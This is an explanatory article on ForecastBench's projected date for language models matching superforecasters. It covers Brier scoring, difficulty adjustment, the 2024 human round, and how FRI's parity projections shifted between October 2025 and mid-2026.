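# ForecastBench's projected date for language models matching superforecasters

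## How ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters

ForecastBench measures how well large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, predict real events. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched it in 2024 and publishes the models' scores beside those of human forecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger extended the trend in the best models' scores in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They projected that in November 2026 models would match superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The 95% interval ran from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026, several systems had probably matched superforecasters, according to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

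The human score in the projection and the July 2026 report comes from 39 superforecasters who made their forecasts once, in July 2024. What it means to match them depends on how FRI ran that exercise and what the benchmark requires.

### Superforecasters and the Brier score

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community in the early 2010s. The project gave the name to roughly the top 2% of its participants. Psychologist Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the ForecastBench paper, co-led the project. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of it, sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses.

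The Brier score measures accuracy on yes/no questions. It is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. For example, if a forecaster gives two events an 80% chance each and only one happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for the event that happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 for the other, for an average of 0.34. That is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%.

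Squaring the gap also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.21 (a 70% chance of 0.09 and a 30% chance of 0.49). Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50% would get.

Since March 2026, FRI has used a rescaled version, the Brier Index, as its headline score. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, defines the index as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50%. Both scores are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were, since anyone can get a Brier score near zero on whether the sun will rise. Comparing forecasters fairly requires either giving them the same questions or correcting for difficulty. FRI added such a correction later.

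### Questions and rounds

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed *ForecastBench* to avoid a weakness in earlier tests of machine forecasting. Those tests used questions with known answers, about events that happened after a model's training data ended. Such a test goes out of date with each new generation of models. The end of the training data is also hard to establish, because later rounds of training can add newer facts and developers have a financial interest in good results. FRI therefore asks only about events whose outcome nobody yet knows, which means waiting weeks or months for a meaningful score.

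FRI's software generates dataset questions by filling templates with data from five regularly updated sources: ACLED, which counts conflict events and protests; DBnomics and FRED, which collect mainly economic series; Wikipedia; and Yahoo! Finance. One 2024 question asked for the probability that the average temperature at Abbeville in northern France would be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts were due. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people trade on outcomes or post probabilities. One market question asked whether the Cavendish variety would fall below half of world banana exports before 2035.

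In 2024 the question bank held 4,375 dataset questions and 2,060 market questions. ACLED alone supplied 3,220, half of the total, so the software draws equally from each source to keep questions about protests and riots from dominating. A small language model removes unsuitable questions such as "Will I finish my homework tonight?"

Forecasters give one probability for each market question, that of the final outcome. For each dataset question, they give up to eight probabilities, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and one, three, five and ten years ahead.

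ForecastBench runs a round every two weeks. Ten days before forecasts are due, the software draws the questions and records the current value of each data series and the current probability on each market. Forecasters can be given that market probability, called the shown price, along with the question. The ten days allow time for a survey of human forecasters when FRI runs one. Teams with models get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, which is too little time to answer them all by hand. Every night after the deadline, the software looks up new outcomes and recalculates the scores. In the 2024 design, it scored forecasts on market questions that were still open by using the platform's latest probability as a provisional outcome.

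The overall score gives equal weight to the average scores on dataset questions and market questions. Dataset questions generate many more forecasts, so each market forecast counts for much more. In the 2024 human comparison, which had 422 dataset forecasts and 76 market forecasts, each market forecast counted about five and a half times as much as a dataset forecast.

The 2024 question sets contained 1,000 questions. Half were ordinary questions, 250 market and 250 dataset. The other half were combination questions, which paired two ordinary questions from the same source and asked for the probabilities that both events would happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. Each dataset pair required 32 probabilities, and a full set required about 11,250, according to *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani,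 Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes later rounds of 500 questions, 250 market and 250 dataset. FRI now keeps one leaderboard for unaided models and another, the Tournament leaderboard, for systems with tools, which it uses to judge parity.

### The 2024 superforecaster round

FRI drew 200 ordinary questions from the 1,000 for the human comparison, split about evenly between the two types. It left out combination questions because expert time is expensive. Forecasts were due on 21 July 2024.

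Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After a short screening survey, each participant was paid $10 to answer 20 questions picked at random from the 200, which took about an hour. Each question received at least 40 responses, and 49 on average.

The 39 superforecasters had nine days and a guaranteed $1,000, with bonuses for accuracy. Each received 20 random questions. A batch of ten dataset and ten market questions would have required 90 separate probabilities. The superforecasters worked alone until roughly halfway through, when Karger and colleagues moved them into a group stage. There they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss each question, revise their answers and take on questions outside their own batch. Many took on more questions, and the average was about eight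 forecasts per question, with a minimum of three. The assigned batches alone would have produced an average of just under four.

Superforecasters, like the best-scoring models, could see the market price when they forecast market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that every market question in the human set included the price and that superforecasters used it. One wrote that a market price of 36% seemed "about right".

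For each question FRI took the median forecast of each group and scored the median as if it were a single forecaster. The models comprised 17 systems under several kinds of prompt, some with news articles or shown prices added. These are the Brier scores over horizons of up to 180 days:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.076–0.116 |
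| Public, median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 | 0.101–0.141 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with shown prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.099–0.146 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without shown prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.113–0.158 |

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, performed about as well as the public and significantly worse than the superforecasters (p < 0.001). The confidence intervals overlap because some sets of questions are harder than others for everybody. All three groups answered the same questions, so Karger and colleagues could compare them question by question and remove most of the variation due to difficulty. Their test assumes that the questions are independent, which they concede may overstate their certainty.

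Some of the market scores were provisional. Dominus reports that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. At least about a quarter of the 76 questions behind the 2024 result must therefore have been scored against the market's estimate at the time, which favours forecasters who stay close to the crowd.

Adding combination questions widened the gap. Superforecasters scored 0.076, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 0.130. The gap widened even though Karger and colleagues put the superforecasters at a disadvantage by calculating their answers as if the two events in each pair were independent.

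### Objections to the human score

The superforecasters' score of 0.096 is for their median forecast, which cancels some individual errors and is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its October 2025 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter writing as aog objected that comparing a single model with a group's median was unfair to the models. The commenter argued that one model should be compared with one superforecaster, or a group of models with a group of people.

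To reach parity, a system must match the median forecast of about eight superforecasters, which is harder than matching an average superforecaster. Using the median probably did not decide the 2024 result. Karger and colleagues also tested a crowd of models, giving three models three prompts written by superforecasters and pooling the nine forecasts for each question. They tried three ways of pooling, and none reached the top ten entries, the tenth of which scored 0.137. The prompts included news but not market prices, which held the pooled forecasts back, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 0.136 without prices. On today's Tournament leaderboard, entrants may combine models as they like, and the leading system in July 2026 did.

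Good Judgment, which had no part in the design, makes the opposite complaint, that the exercise made superforecasters look worse than they are. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), it objected that participants faced a large volume of questions under severe time constraints and did not work in teams. Good Judgment normally puts 16 or more people on a question, with structured ways of combining their views and "red teams" to attack the reasoning. In *Not So Fast* (July 2026), it described the superforecasters as "working largely alone, with minimal updating".

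Good Judgment's statement that the superforecasters "did not work in teams" leaves out the group stage that Karger and colleagues built into the design. That stage gave the 39 superforecasters perhaps four or five days to read each other's reasoning, argue and revise. They had no standing teams, and Good Judgment may be right that little exchange took place on some questions, since a question with three forecasts leaves each forecaster few people to argue with. Good Judgment's forecasters normally revise their forecasts for as long as a question stays open. In ForecastBench, people and models both submit for a single due date, so the benchmark does not test this part of superforecasters' work.

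Good Judgment cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals. Given those results, a fuller team process would probably have brought the human score below 0.096, but the company doesn't estimate by how much. Good Judgment also sells this process, which is a good reason to test its effect experimentally.

### The first extrapolations

In 2024, Karger and colleagues estimated how capable a model would need to be to match the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.096, but they gave no date. They plotted models' Brier scores against two other measures, fitted a straight line to each plot and found where it met the superforecasters' score.

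One measure was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Models with higher ratings tended to forecast better (a correlation of −0.68), and models were estimated to match superforecasters at a rating of 1406, with a 95% interval of 1346 to 1633. The trend line printed with the chart reaches the superforecasters' score of 0.096 at about 1376, a difference too large for rounding to explain.

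Models passed both figures within months. In February 2025 a version of GPT-4o scored 1377, according to Capacity Media's *Grok 3 shatters AI benchmarks as Musk’s xAI takes aim at OpenAI*, and an early version of xAI's Grok 3 scored 1402, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Grok-3 (codename “chocolate”) is now #1 in Chatbot Arena* (2025). Sharma (2025) reported in *Gemini 2.5 Pro is Now #1 on Chatbot Arena with Impressive Jump* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in late March, 40 points ahead of Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, so its score was well above 1406.

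No model had matched the superforecasters by then, or for some time after. In October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench was GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 after FRI adjusted for difficulty. Bastani and colleagues noted that their models had no access to news and that better-equipped systems would probably have done better. Even so, FRI reported parity about sixteen months after a model passed 1406. The interval was wide enough to still hold, since the highest rating in LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* for late October 2026 is 1528, on a scale that now corrects for writing style, and the upper bound was 1633. Arena ratings explained less than half of the variation in forecasting scores, and a model's rating can rise because its answers are more pleasant to read, even if its forecasts don't improve.

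The other measure was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The estimated crossing point was 6.49×10²⁶ operations, with an interval from 9.69×10²⁵ to 8.65×10²⁸, a range of almost 900 times. The correlation only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ operations, which is inside the interval and a little below the estimate. Poleg notes in *Frontier training compute* that figures for recent and undisclosed models remain uncertain, so nobody outside the companies can say when a model passed the estimate, or whether that happened before or after parity.

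## The October 2025 projection and how it was calculated

To project a parity date, FRI first needed to know how far the best model was behind the superforecasters. In October 2025 that model was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seven months after the superforecasters submitted their forecasts. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had answered none of the same questions, so Bastani and colleagues had to infer the gap from other models' scores. Good Judgment later objected that the comparison was "extrapolated, not head-to-head", though it called FRI's method a serious attempt to deal with the problem.

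### Adjusting for difficulty

Raw Brier scores depend more on the questions than on the forecaster. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores on a sample of ForecastBench questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 77% of the variation on ForecastBench to the question and 3.2% to the model. A lead of 0.02 in raw Brier score could easily come from an easier set of questions.

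FRI's remedy is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. For each question, Murphy gives the formula as:

adjusted score = raw Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions

The adjustment reduces the penalty for a poor forecast on a hard question and the credit for a good forecast on an easy one. The last term is the same for every forecaster and puts the result back on the usual scale.

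To estimate the difficulty of dataset questions, FRI uses a two-way fixed-effects model, a regression that splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, writes out a model of this kind:

score = overall average + forecaster effect + question effect + error

The question effect is how difficult a question is. The forecaster effect is how much better or worse a forecaster does than others would on the same questions. The regression estimates all the effects together, so a model that took part in two rounds helps show which round was harder.

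Suppose that superforecasters and an older model answer round A, and that the older model and a newer one answer round B, with these raw scores:

| Forecaster | Round A | Round B |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | – |
| Older model | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Newer model | – | 0.17 |

The newer model's raw score is 0.07 worse than the superforecasters'. But the older model scored 0.05 worse in round B than in round A, so if its ability did not change, round B was harder by 0.05. Subtracting 0.05 from the newer model's score gives 0.12, which is 0.02 worse than the superforecasters' score.

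This estimate depends on two comparisons, one between superforecasters and the older model and one between the older and newer models, and each has its own sampling error. If each has a standard error of 0.01 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the final gap is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. With four comparisons in the chain, it is 0.02, as large as the gap. Many models take part in each ForecastBench round, so the regression uses many parallel chains, which reduces the error. But Bastani and colleagues warn that confidence in the ranking falls as the overlap in questions shrinks, and they describe GPT-4.5's position relative to the superforecasters as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

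Having many models does not prevent error if their performance all changes in the same direction over time. A model's knowledge ends with its training data, so the older model may do worse in round B only because its information is out of date. The regression would treat this as extra difficulty and make the newer model look better than it is. According to Dominus, FRI drops models from the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past the end of their training data. This reduces the error but does not remove it, since a model's information also ages during that year.

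### Market questions and a worked example

On the Tournament leaderboard, FRI uses the market's own squared error as the difficulty of a market question. If a market stood at 80% on the day forecasts were due and the event did not happen, the question's difficulty is 0.64. Every market question has a market price, so FRI can use the market to compare forecasters from any two rounds without a chain of models to link them.

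Dominus retraced the calculation for the superforecasters' median forecast, using the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026:

1. The superforecasters' raw Brier score was 0.0830.
2. The market's Brier score on the same questions was 0.1003.
3. The difference is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173. The minus sign means that the superforecasters were more accurate than the market.
4. The average difficulty of all market questions was 0.0769, and adding it gives an adjusted score of 0.0596.

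The adjusted score is much better than the raw one because the superforecasters happened to get harder questions than average. The average difficulty also changes as more questions resolve, so the superforecasters' published score can change even though they made no new forecasts. Their overall score was 0.096 in 2024, before FRI introduced the adjustment, and 0.081 in October 2025.

The method assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on hard questions as on easy ones, but Dominus found that it isn't. When the market's squared error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.067, so the method slightly favours forecasters with harder questions. This could have made the superforecasters look better than they should. However, when Dominus corrected for how close to certain the market was on each of their questions, the result barely changed, moving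 from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

FRI also tested the adjustment in simulations, where it knew each forecaster's true skill. Dominus reports the results from FRI's technical report on the updated ranking method. The figures are rank correlations with the true order, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Scoring method | Correlation with true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
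| Peer Score (compares forecasters with others on the same question) | 0.81 |
| Brier Skill Score (compares forecasters with a reference forecast) | 0.78 |
| Ordinary Brier score | 0.64 |

The adjustment clearly ranks forecasters more accurately than the alternatives do. But a parity date also depends on the size of the gap between forecasters, which a rank correlation does not measure.

### Two leaderboards and a 50-day wait

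FRI introduced the adjustment in October 2025, along with two leaderboards. On the Baseline leaderboard, models work without tools, fine-tuning or shown prices, so the scores reflect progress in the models themselves. The Tournament leaderboard allows any enhancement, and its models receive the shown price with each market question. FRI based most of its October results, including the headline date, on the Tournament leaderboard.

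The Baseline leaderboard uses the two-way model for both market and dataset questions. FRI told Dominus that the market price is a suitable yardstick for systems with tools, but not for models without them. FRI also said it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

New models join a leaderboard only after 50 days of forecasts, because earlier scores are too unstable. In FRI's analysis, as Dominus summarises it, rankings on market questions levelled off at a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9, and after 50 days about 70% of the models in the top quarter stayed there. There is still a considerable chance that the wrong model is in first place. Because of this wait, the projection also left out OpenAI's GPT-5, which made its first forecasts on 31 August 2025 and was due on the leaderboard on 20 October.

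### The straight line to November 2026

GPT-4.5's adjusted score of 0.101 was 0.020 worse than the superforecasters' 0.081, a gap that Bastani and colleagues called modest. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. GPT-4.5's score was 60% of the way from there to a perfect 0, and the superforecasters' was 68%. The public's median forecast, which had ranked second to the superforecasters a year earlier, had dropped to 22nd place.

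GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 0.131. Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores and found that they improved by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued, the models would match the superforecasters' score in November 2026.

Kučinskas and colleagues later described the data behind FRI's trend lines as "a small number of SOTA models over roughly two years". SOTA (state of the art) here presumably means models that had the best score when they were released. FRI almost certainly plotted scores against release dates. GPT-4.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and its score was 0.030 better, an improvement of 0.0157 a year, which is very close to FRI's figure. Dating models by their first forecasts would have produced a much steeper line, because ForecastBench did not begin until July 2024.

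If the line is plotted against model release dates, the projection was that a model released around November 2026 would match the superforecasters. Because of the 50-day wait, that model would reach the leaderboard around the turn of the year at the earliest.

At 0.016 a year, GPT-4.5's gap of 0.020 would close 1.25 years after February 2025, in May 2026. FRI's date is six months later because the fitted line does not pass through GPT-4.5. Counting back from November 2026 at the same rate puts the line at about 0.109 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was 0.008 better than the trend, or half a year ahead of it. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4 was about 0.009 better than the trend. Other models in the fit must have been worse than the trend, since a least-squares line has points on both sides.

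The projection could reasonably start from either the fitted line or GPT-4.5's score. The best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one, which favours the fitted line. But parity requires only one system to reach the superforecasters' score, and if the leader is usually ahead of the trend, it will get there before the trend line does.

### Why the overall date came last

Bastani and colleagues also fitted separate lines for the two types of question:

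| Questions | Best model | Improvement per year | Parity date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | o3 | 0.020 | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 |
| Market | GPT-4.5 | 0.015 | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 |
| Overall | GPT-4.5 | 0.016 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |

The overall date is five months later than the later of the other two, even though the overall score weights the two question types equally. If all three lines were fitted to the same models, the overall line would be the average of the other two and would reach the superforecasters' score between March and June 2026. Based on the figures in the table, that would happen around the end of April.

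A likely explanation is that each line uses the models that led on that measure, though this is an inference. OpenAI's o3 was best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was best on market questions. The separate lines would then follow the best model in each category, while the overall line requires one model to be good at both. If so, November 2026 is the right headline date, because FRI judges parity on the overall score. The intervals are also wide enough that the three dates could differ by chance, and the interval for market questions begins seven months before FRI published it.

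### Copied prices

GPT-4.5 led on market questions even though several newer models had joined ForecastBench since its release. Bastani and colleagues traced this to several models copying the market prices they were shown. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 were identical to the price, and the median difference was half a percentage point.

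A model that repeats the market price it is shown gets roughly the market's accuracy, regardless of its own forecasting ability. Once the leading models do this, newer ones gain little by copying the price more exactly, and the trend flattens. On the Baseline leaderboard, where models have no price to copy, scores on market questions improved by 0.036 a year, more than twice as fast as on the Tournament leaderboard.

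Bastani and colleagues regard the Baseline trend as the more accurate measure of progress. It rises quickly partly because it starts low. Dominus compared FRI's own runs and found that the median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5% when models weren't shown market prices, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1% when they were. The Baseline trend is also a poor basis for a parity date because the superforecasters had seen the prices.

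Copying the market price could not have brought models level with the superforecasters on market questions. Across 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus calculated a Brier score of 0.0843 for the price shown to models and 0.0767 for the price on the day forecasts were due. A model that always copied the shown price would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the due-date price, while the superforecasters scored 0.017 better than it. Looking up the latest price would remove only the 0.008 gap. Models could therefore meet the March 2026 date for market questions only if they started to improve on the market's forecasts, which GPT-4.5 was hardly attempting. Better models might also search for market prices without being told to, and Bastani and colleagues expected this to make the distinction between the two leaderboards less clear.

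### How much the projection could bear

Kučinskas and colleagues explain that FRI's 95% interval reflects uncertainty in fitting the line, but does not allow for the possibility that progress stops being linear. Bastani and colleagues had given reasons why it might: the last stretch could be the hardest, and superforecasters could improve, partly by using language models.

The interval also appears to leave out the uncertainty in the superforecasters' score. In a copy of the April 2026 leaderboard in Murphy's paper, their 95% interval, converted back to Brier scores, ran from about 0.075 to 0.095, or 0.010 either side of their score. With models improving by 0.016 a year, an error of that size would move the parity date by nearly eight months in either direction.

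One source of error could have made the projected date too late. Bastani and colleagues fitted the line to models with simple prompts and no access to news, while opening the Tournament leaderboard to systems with search, fine-tuning and combined forecasts. If those systems were better from the start, scores would jump by an amount that no one could predict from the earlier trend.

Bastani and colleagues presented the projection as a test of two public estimates. In a podcast episode, the statistician Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. Bastani and colleagues concluded that Cowen's estimate was closer. Even the late end of their interval was little more than two years away. Parity on ForecastBench would take ten years only if GPT-4.5's gap of 0.020 closed at 0.002 a year,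 an eighth of the measured rate. Silver could still be right about forecasting more broadly, since ForecastBench covers only yes/no questions. Bastani and colleagues accept that superforecasters may keep their lead on more complex ones.

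## How the projected date moved between October 2025 and spring 2026

FRI recalculated the parity date as new systems joined the leaderboard and more questions resolved. On 8 January 2026 the date was October 2026, a month earlier than first projected. Later that month, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, gave November 2026 again. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues gave two later dates, one for each of the metrics FRI was switching between.

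| Published | Questions and metric | Parity date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall, Brier score | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |
| October 2025 | Dataset, Brier score | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 |
| October 2025 | Market, Brier score | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 |
| 8 January 2026 | Overall, Brier score | October 2026 | December 2025 – September 2027 |
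| Later in January 2026 | Overall, Brier score | November 2026 | January 2026 – November 2027 |
| Later in January 2026 | Dataset, Brier score | June 2026 | not given |
| Later in January 2026 | Market, Brier score | August 2026 | not given |
| March 2026 | Overall, Brier score | March 2027 | February 2026 – January 2028 |
| March 2026 | Overall, Brier Index | May 2027 | April 2026 – May 2028 |

Between October and January, the market date moved five months later, while the dataset date stayed at June 2026. The overall date was later than both in January, as it had been in October. FRI does not seem to have announced another date between April and June 2026, and its July report of parity does not include one.

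### Outside systems join the leaderboard

The October line came from FRI's own runs of models with simple prompts and no news. By January, outside teams had entered systems that used search tools and combined forecasts. Two of them, from xAI and a company called Cassi, tied for second place, behind the superforecasters and ahead of all FRI's own runs, including those of GPT-5, o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

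xAI did little beyond giving its model tools. An early version of Grok 4.20 received each question, could search the web and the social network X and run Python code, and made eight forecasts, which xAI averaged. Averaging matters because a model can give quite different answers to the same question on different runs. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a forecasting system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs in New York and trace this instability to missed information, fixation on a wrong base rate and plain randomness. They found a simple average hard to beat. When they asked a language model to weigh up the separate forecasts and choose a final figure, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the average.

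Cassi's longer process breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent articles and filters them for relevance. Several models (o3 and GPT-5 in this run) then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces a final probability. On market questions, if the forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews it and may adjust it. Bastani and colleagues report that the system scored nearly 0.01 better with this review step than without it, which is more than half of the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters at the time. If the figure refers to the overall score, the gain on market questions alone was nearly 0.02, since they make up half of that score.

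The two teams that described their methods in detail disagree about whether models' forecasts are well calibrated. Cassi makes no statistical correction to its final forecasts, because it found that current models' probabilities are already broadly accurate. Alur and colleagues found that models give probabilities too close to 50%, perhaps 60% for an event whose true probability is 85%, so they use a formula to push forecasts away from 50%.

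Search and averaging did not improve scores well beyond the October trend. Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 in January, 0.017 worse than the superforecasters. The October line fell by 0.016 a year and was due to reach parity in November 2026, which implied a gap of about 0.017 in October 2025, when xAI ran its model. Grok 4.20 was therefore almost exactly on the line, and the projected date in late January was, unsurprisingly, the same as the original one.

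### The slip to March 2027

Kučinskas and colleagues list March 2027 as the "previous" date by Brier score, so the four-month delay came before the change of metric. They give no reason for the delay.

The top models' scores don't explain the delay in the projected date, because the same two systems were in second place in January and March, 0.017 behind the superforecasters both times. Something else in the fit must have changed, but the change could have been small. Assuming the line passed through Grok 4.20's score, the projected date would move from November to March if the yearly improvement fell from about 0.016 to 0.012, or if the rate stayed the same and the whole line moved back by 0.005.

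A line fitted to a handful of models could easily shift this much. FRI rescores every model as questions resolve, which can change older scores and which models count as the best of their time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash were also due on the leaderboard in late February, but neither displaced the leaders, so they would have affected the line only if FRI's fit included models that did not set a record.

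### From Brier score to Brier Index

The projected date's further move from March to May 2027 came entirely from the change of metric. In March 2026 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the best models 0.103. Subtracting the square root of each score from one gives a Brier Index of about 70.6% for the superforecasters and 67.9% for the models.

A forecaster who gave a 70.6% chance to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't would have an index of 70.6%. The index is not the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to the rest would be on the correct side every time but have an index of only 51%.

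FRI fits a straight line in either metric, but the square root turns a straight line in one into a curve in the other. Suppose the best model's Brier score improves by exactly 0.016 a year until it reaches the superforecasters' 0.086:

| Year | Brier score | Brier Index | Gain in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | 63.4% | – |
| 1 | 0.118 | 65.6% | 2.3 points |
| 2 | 0.102 | 68.1% | 2.4 points |
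| 3 | 0.086 | 70.7% | 2.6 points |

The index rises by more each year, even though the Brier score improves by a constant amount. A straight line fitted in year 2 to the first three index values misses this acceleration. The Brier scores reach parity at the end of year 3, but the line doesn't reach 70.7% until about a month and a half later. FRI's two-month delay has the same cause.

Kučinskas and colleagues say they have no strong evidence that progress is closer to a straight line in one metric than in the other, so neither date is better supported. They chose the index because it is easier to read.

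FRI's post originally described the index as strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out the error, and FRI withdrew the claim on 5 March. On a single question, someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect an index of 58% by reporting 70% (a 70% chance of scoring 70% and a 30% chance of scoring 30%), but an index of 70% by reporting 100%.

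This reward for exaggeration shrinks quickly as questions are added. In FRI's example with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best forecast is very close to 70%. ForecastBench scores each system on hundreds of questions. FRI also averages the Brier scores before converting them, so forecasters rank in the same order on the index as on the Brier score.

### Why the superforecasters' score kept changing

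Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% to 75.6%, although they had made no forecasts since July 2024. Their adjusted Brier score includes the average difficulty of all market questions, which rose by 36.9% over the four months, as Dominus calculated. Working back from those figures gives:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
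| Average difficulty of market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Adjusted Brier score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3% | 75.6% |

The superforecasters' lead over the market was the same in August as in April. Their overall index fell from 70.6% in March to 69.3% in early July, according to Lightning Rod, a company that competes on ForecastBench.

Comparisons based on these published figures can mislead. In April, Good Judgment noted that the best AI system had an index of 75.8% on market questions, against the superforecasters' 80.3%. It converted these to Brier scores of about 0.059 and 0.039 and concluded that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. Using August's average difficulty, the same forecasts would score about 0.079 and 0.060, and the AI's error rate would be only a third larger. The difference between the Brier scores is 0.020 in both months, so it is safer to quote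 than the ratio.

For the same reason, harder questions cannot move a parity date calculated from Brier scores, because the constant is added equally to the models' and the superforecasters' scores. They can move a date calculated from the Brier Index, because its square root shrinks a given gap between Brier scores when both scores are worse. The shift is probably only a few weeks, since the entire change of metric moved the date by only two months. Dominus found that on 4 March FRI's leaderboard file switched from Brier scores to the index without any change in the column names, which could mislead anyone redoing the calculation from that file.

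### What the interval covers

The 95% intervals account only for error in the fitted line. They are still about two years wide because the line is fitted to so few models.

All the overall dates in the table, from October 2026 to May 2027, fall inside all five overall intervals, so the date moved little relative to those intervals. But the five estimates share most of their data and should therefore agree much more closely than independent estimates would. A shift of seven months in half a year, while the same systems led from January to March, shows how much the date depends on choices that the intervals don't account for.

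The choice of metric moved the central date by two months and the late end of the interval by four. The choice of models can matter more. Kučinskas and colleagues illustrate the pace of progress with only two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 and Grok 4.20 from October 2025. The index rose by 2.4 points between them, leaving a gap of 2.7 points to superforecasters. At that pace, models would reach parity about thirteen and a half months after October 2025, around the end of November 2026. FRI's fitted line, based on the same leaderboard, gave May 2027, nearly half a year later.

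The scatter of past scores around the trend can't be used to estimate the chance that the trend will break, so a realistic interval would have to be wider, and how much wider is a matter of judgment.

### Other estimates of the date

People asked for their own judgment mostly expected parity later. In February 2026, FRI published results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. It asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' 2024 score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the median answers:

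| Group | Median year |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 |
| Experts | 2030 |
| Public | 2033 |

All three are later than November 2027, the end of FRI's January interval. One superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard for AI" because it would require excellent calibration and consistency across many odd types of question. Many respondents also doubted that beating the score would mean much.

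Alur and colleagues, by contrast, had announced in November 2025 that their system already matched superforecasters. On two past rounds of ForecastBench questions, it had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. This was a backtest, so the outcomes were already known when the system made its forecasts. Its searches were supposed to return only material from before the original deadline, but that is hard to enforce because a search can turn up a page updated after the event.

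Alur and colleagues built a tool to detect these leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. Even that rate could account for the system's lead over the superforecasters, which was only 0.003. If a leak turns an average forecast into a perfect one, leaks on about 3% of questions would produce the whole lead, and each question involves many search results. Without the lead, the system would still be close to the superforecasters, so the claim of rough equality could survive some leakage. A live test would settle the matter, but theirs covered only 64 prediction markets, with no superforecasters to compare against. They accept that this was too few to distinguish the system from the market consensus.

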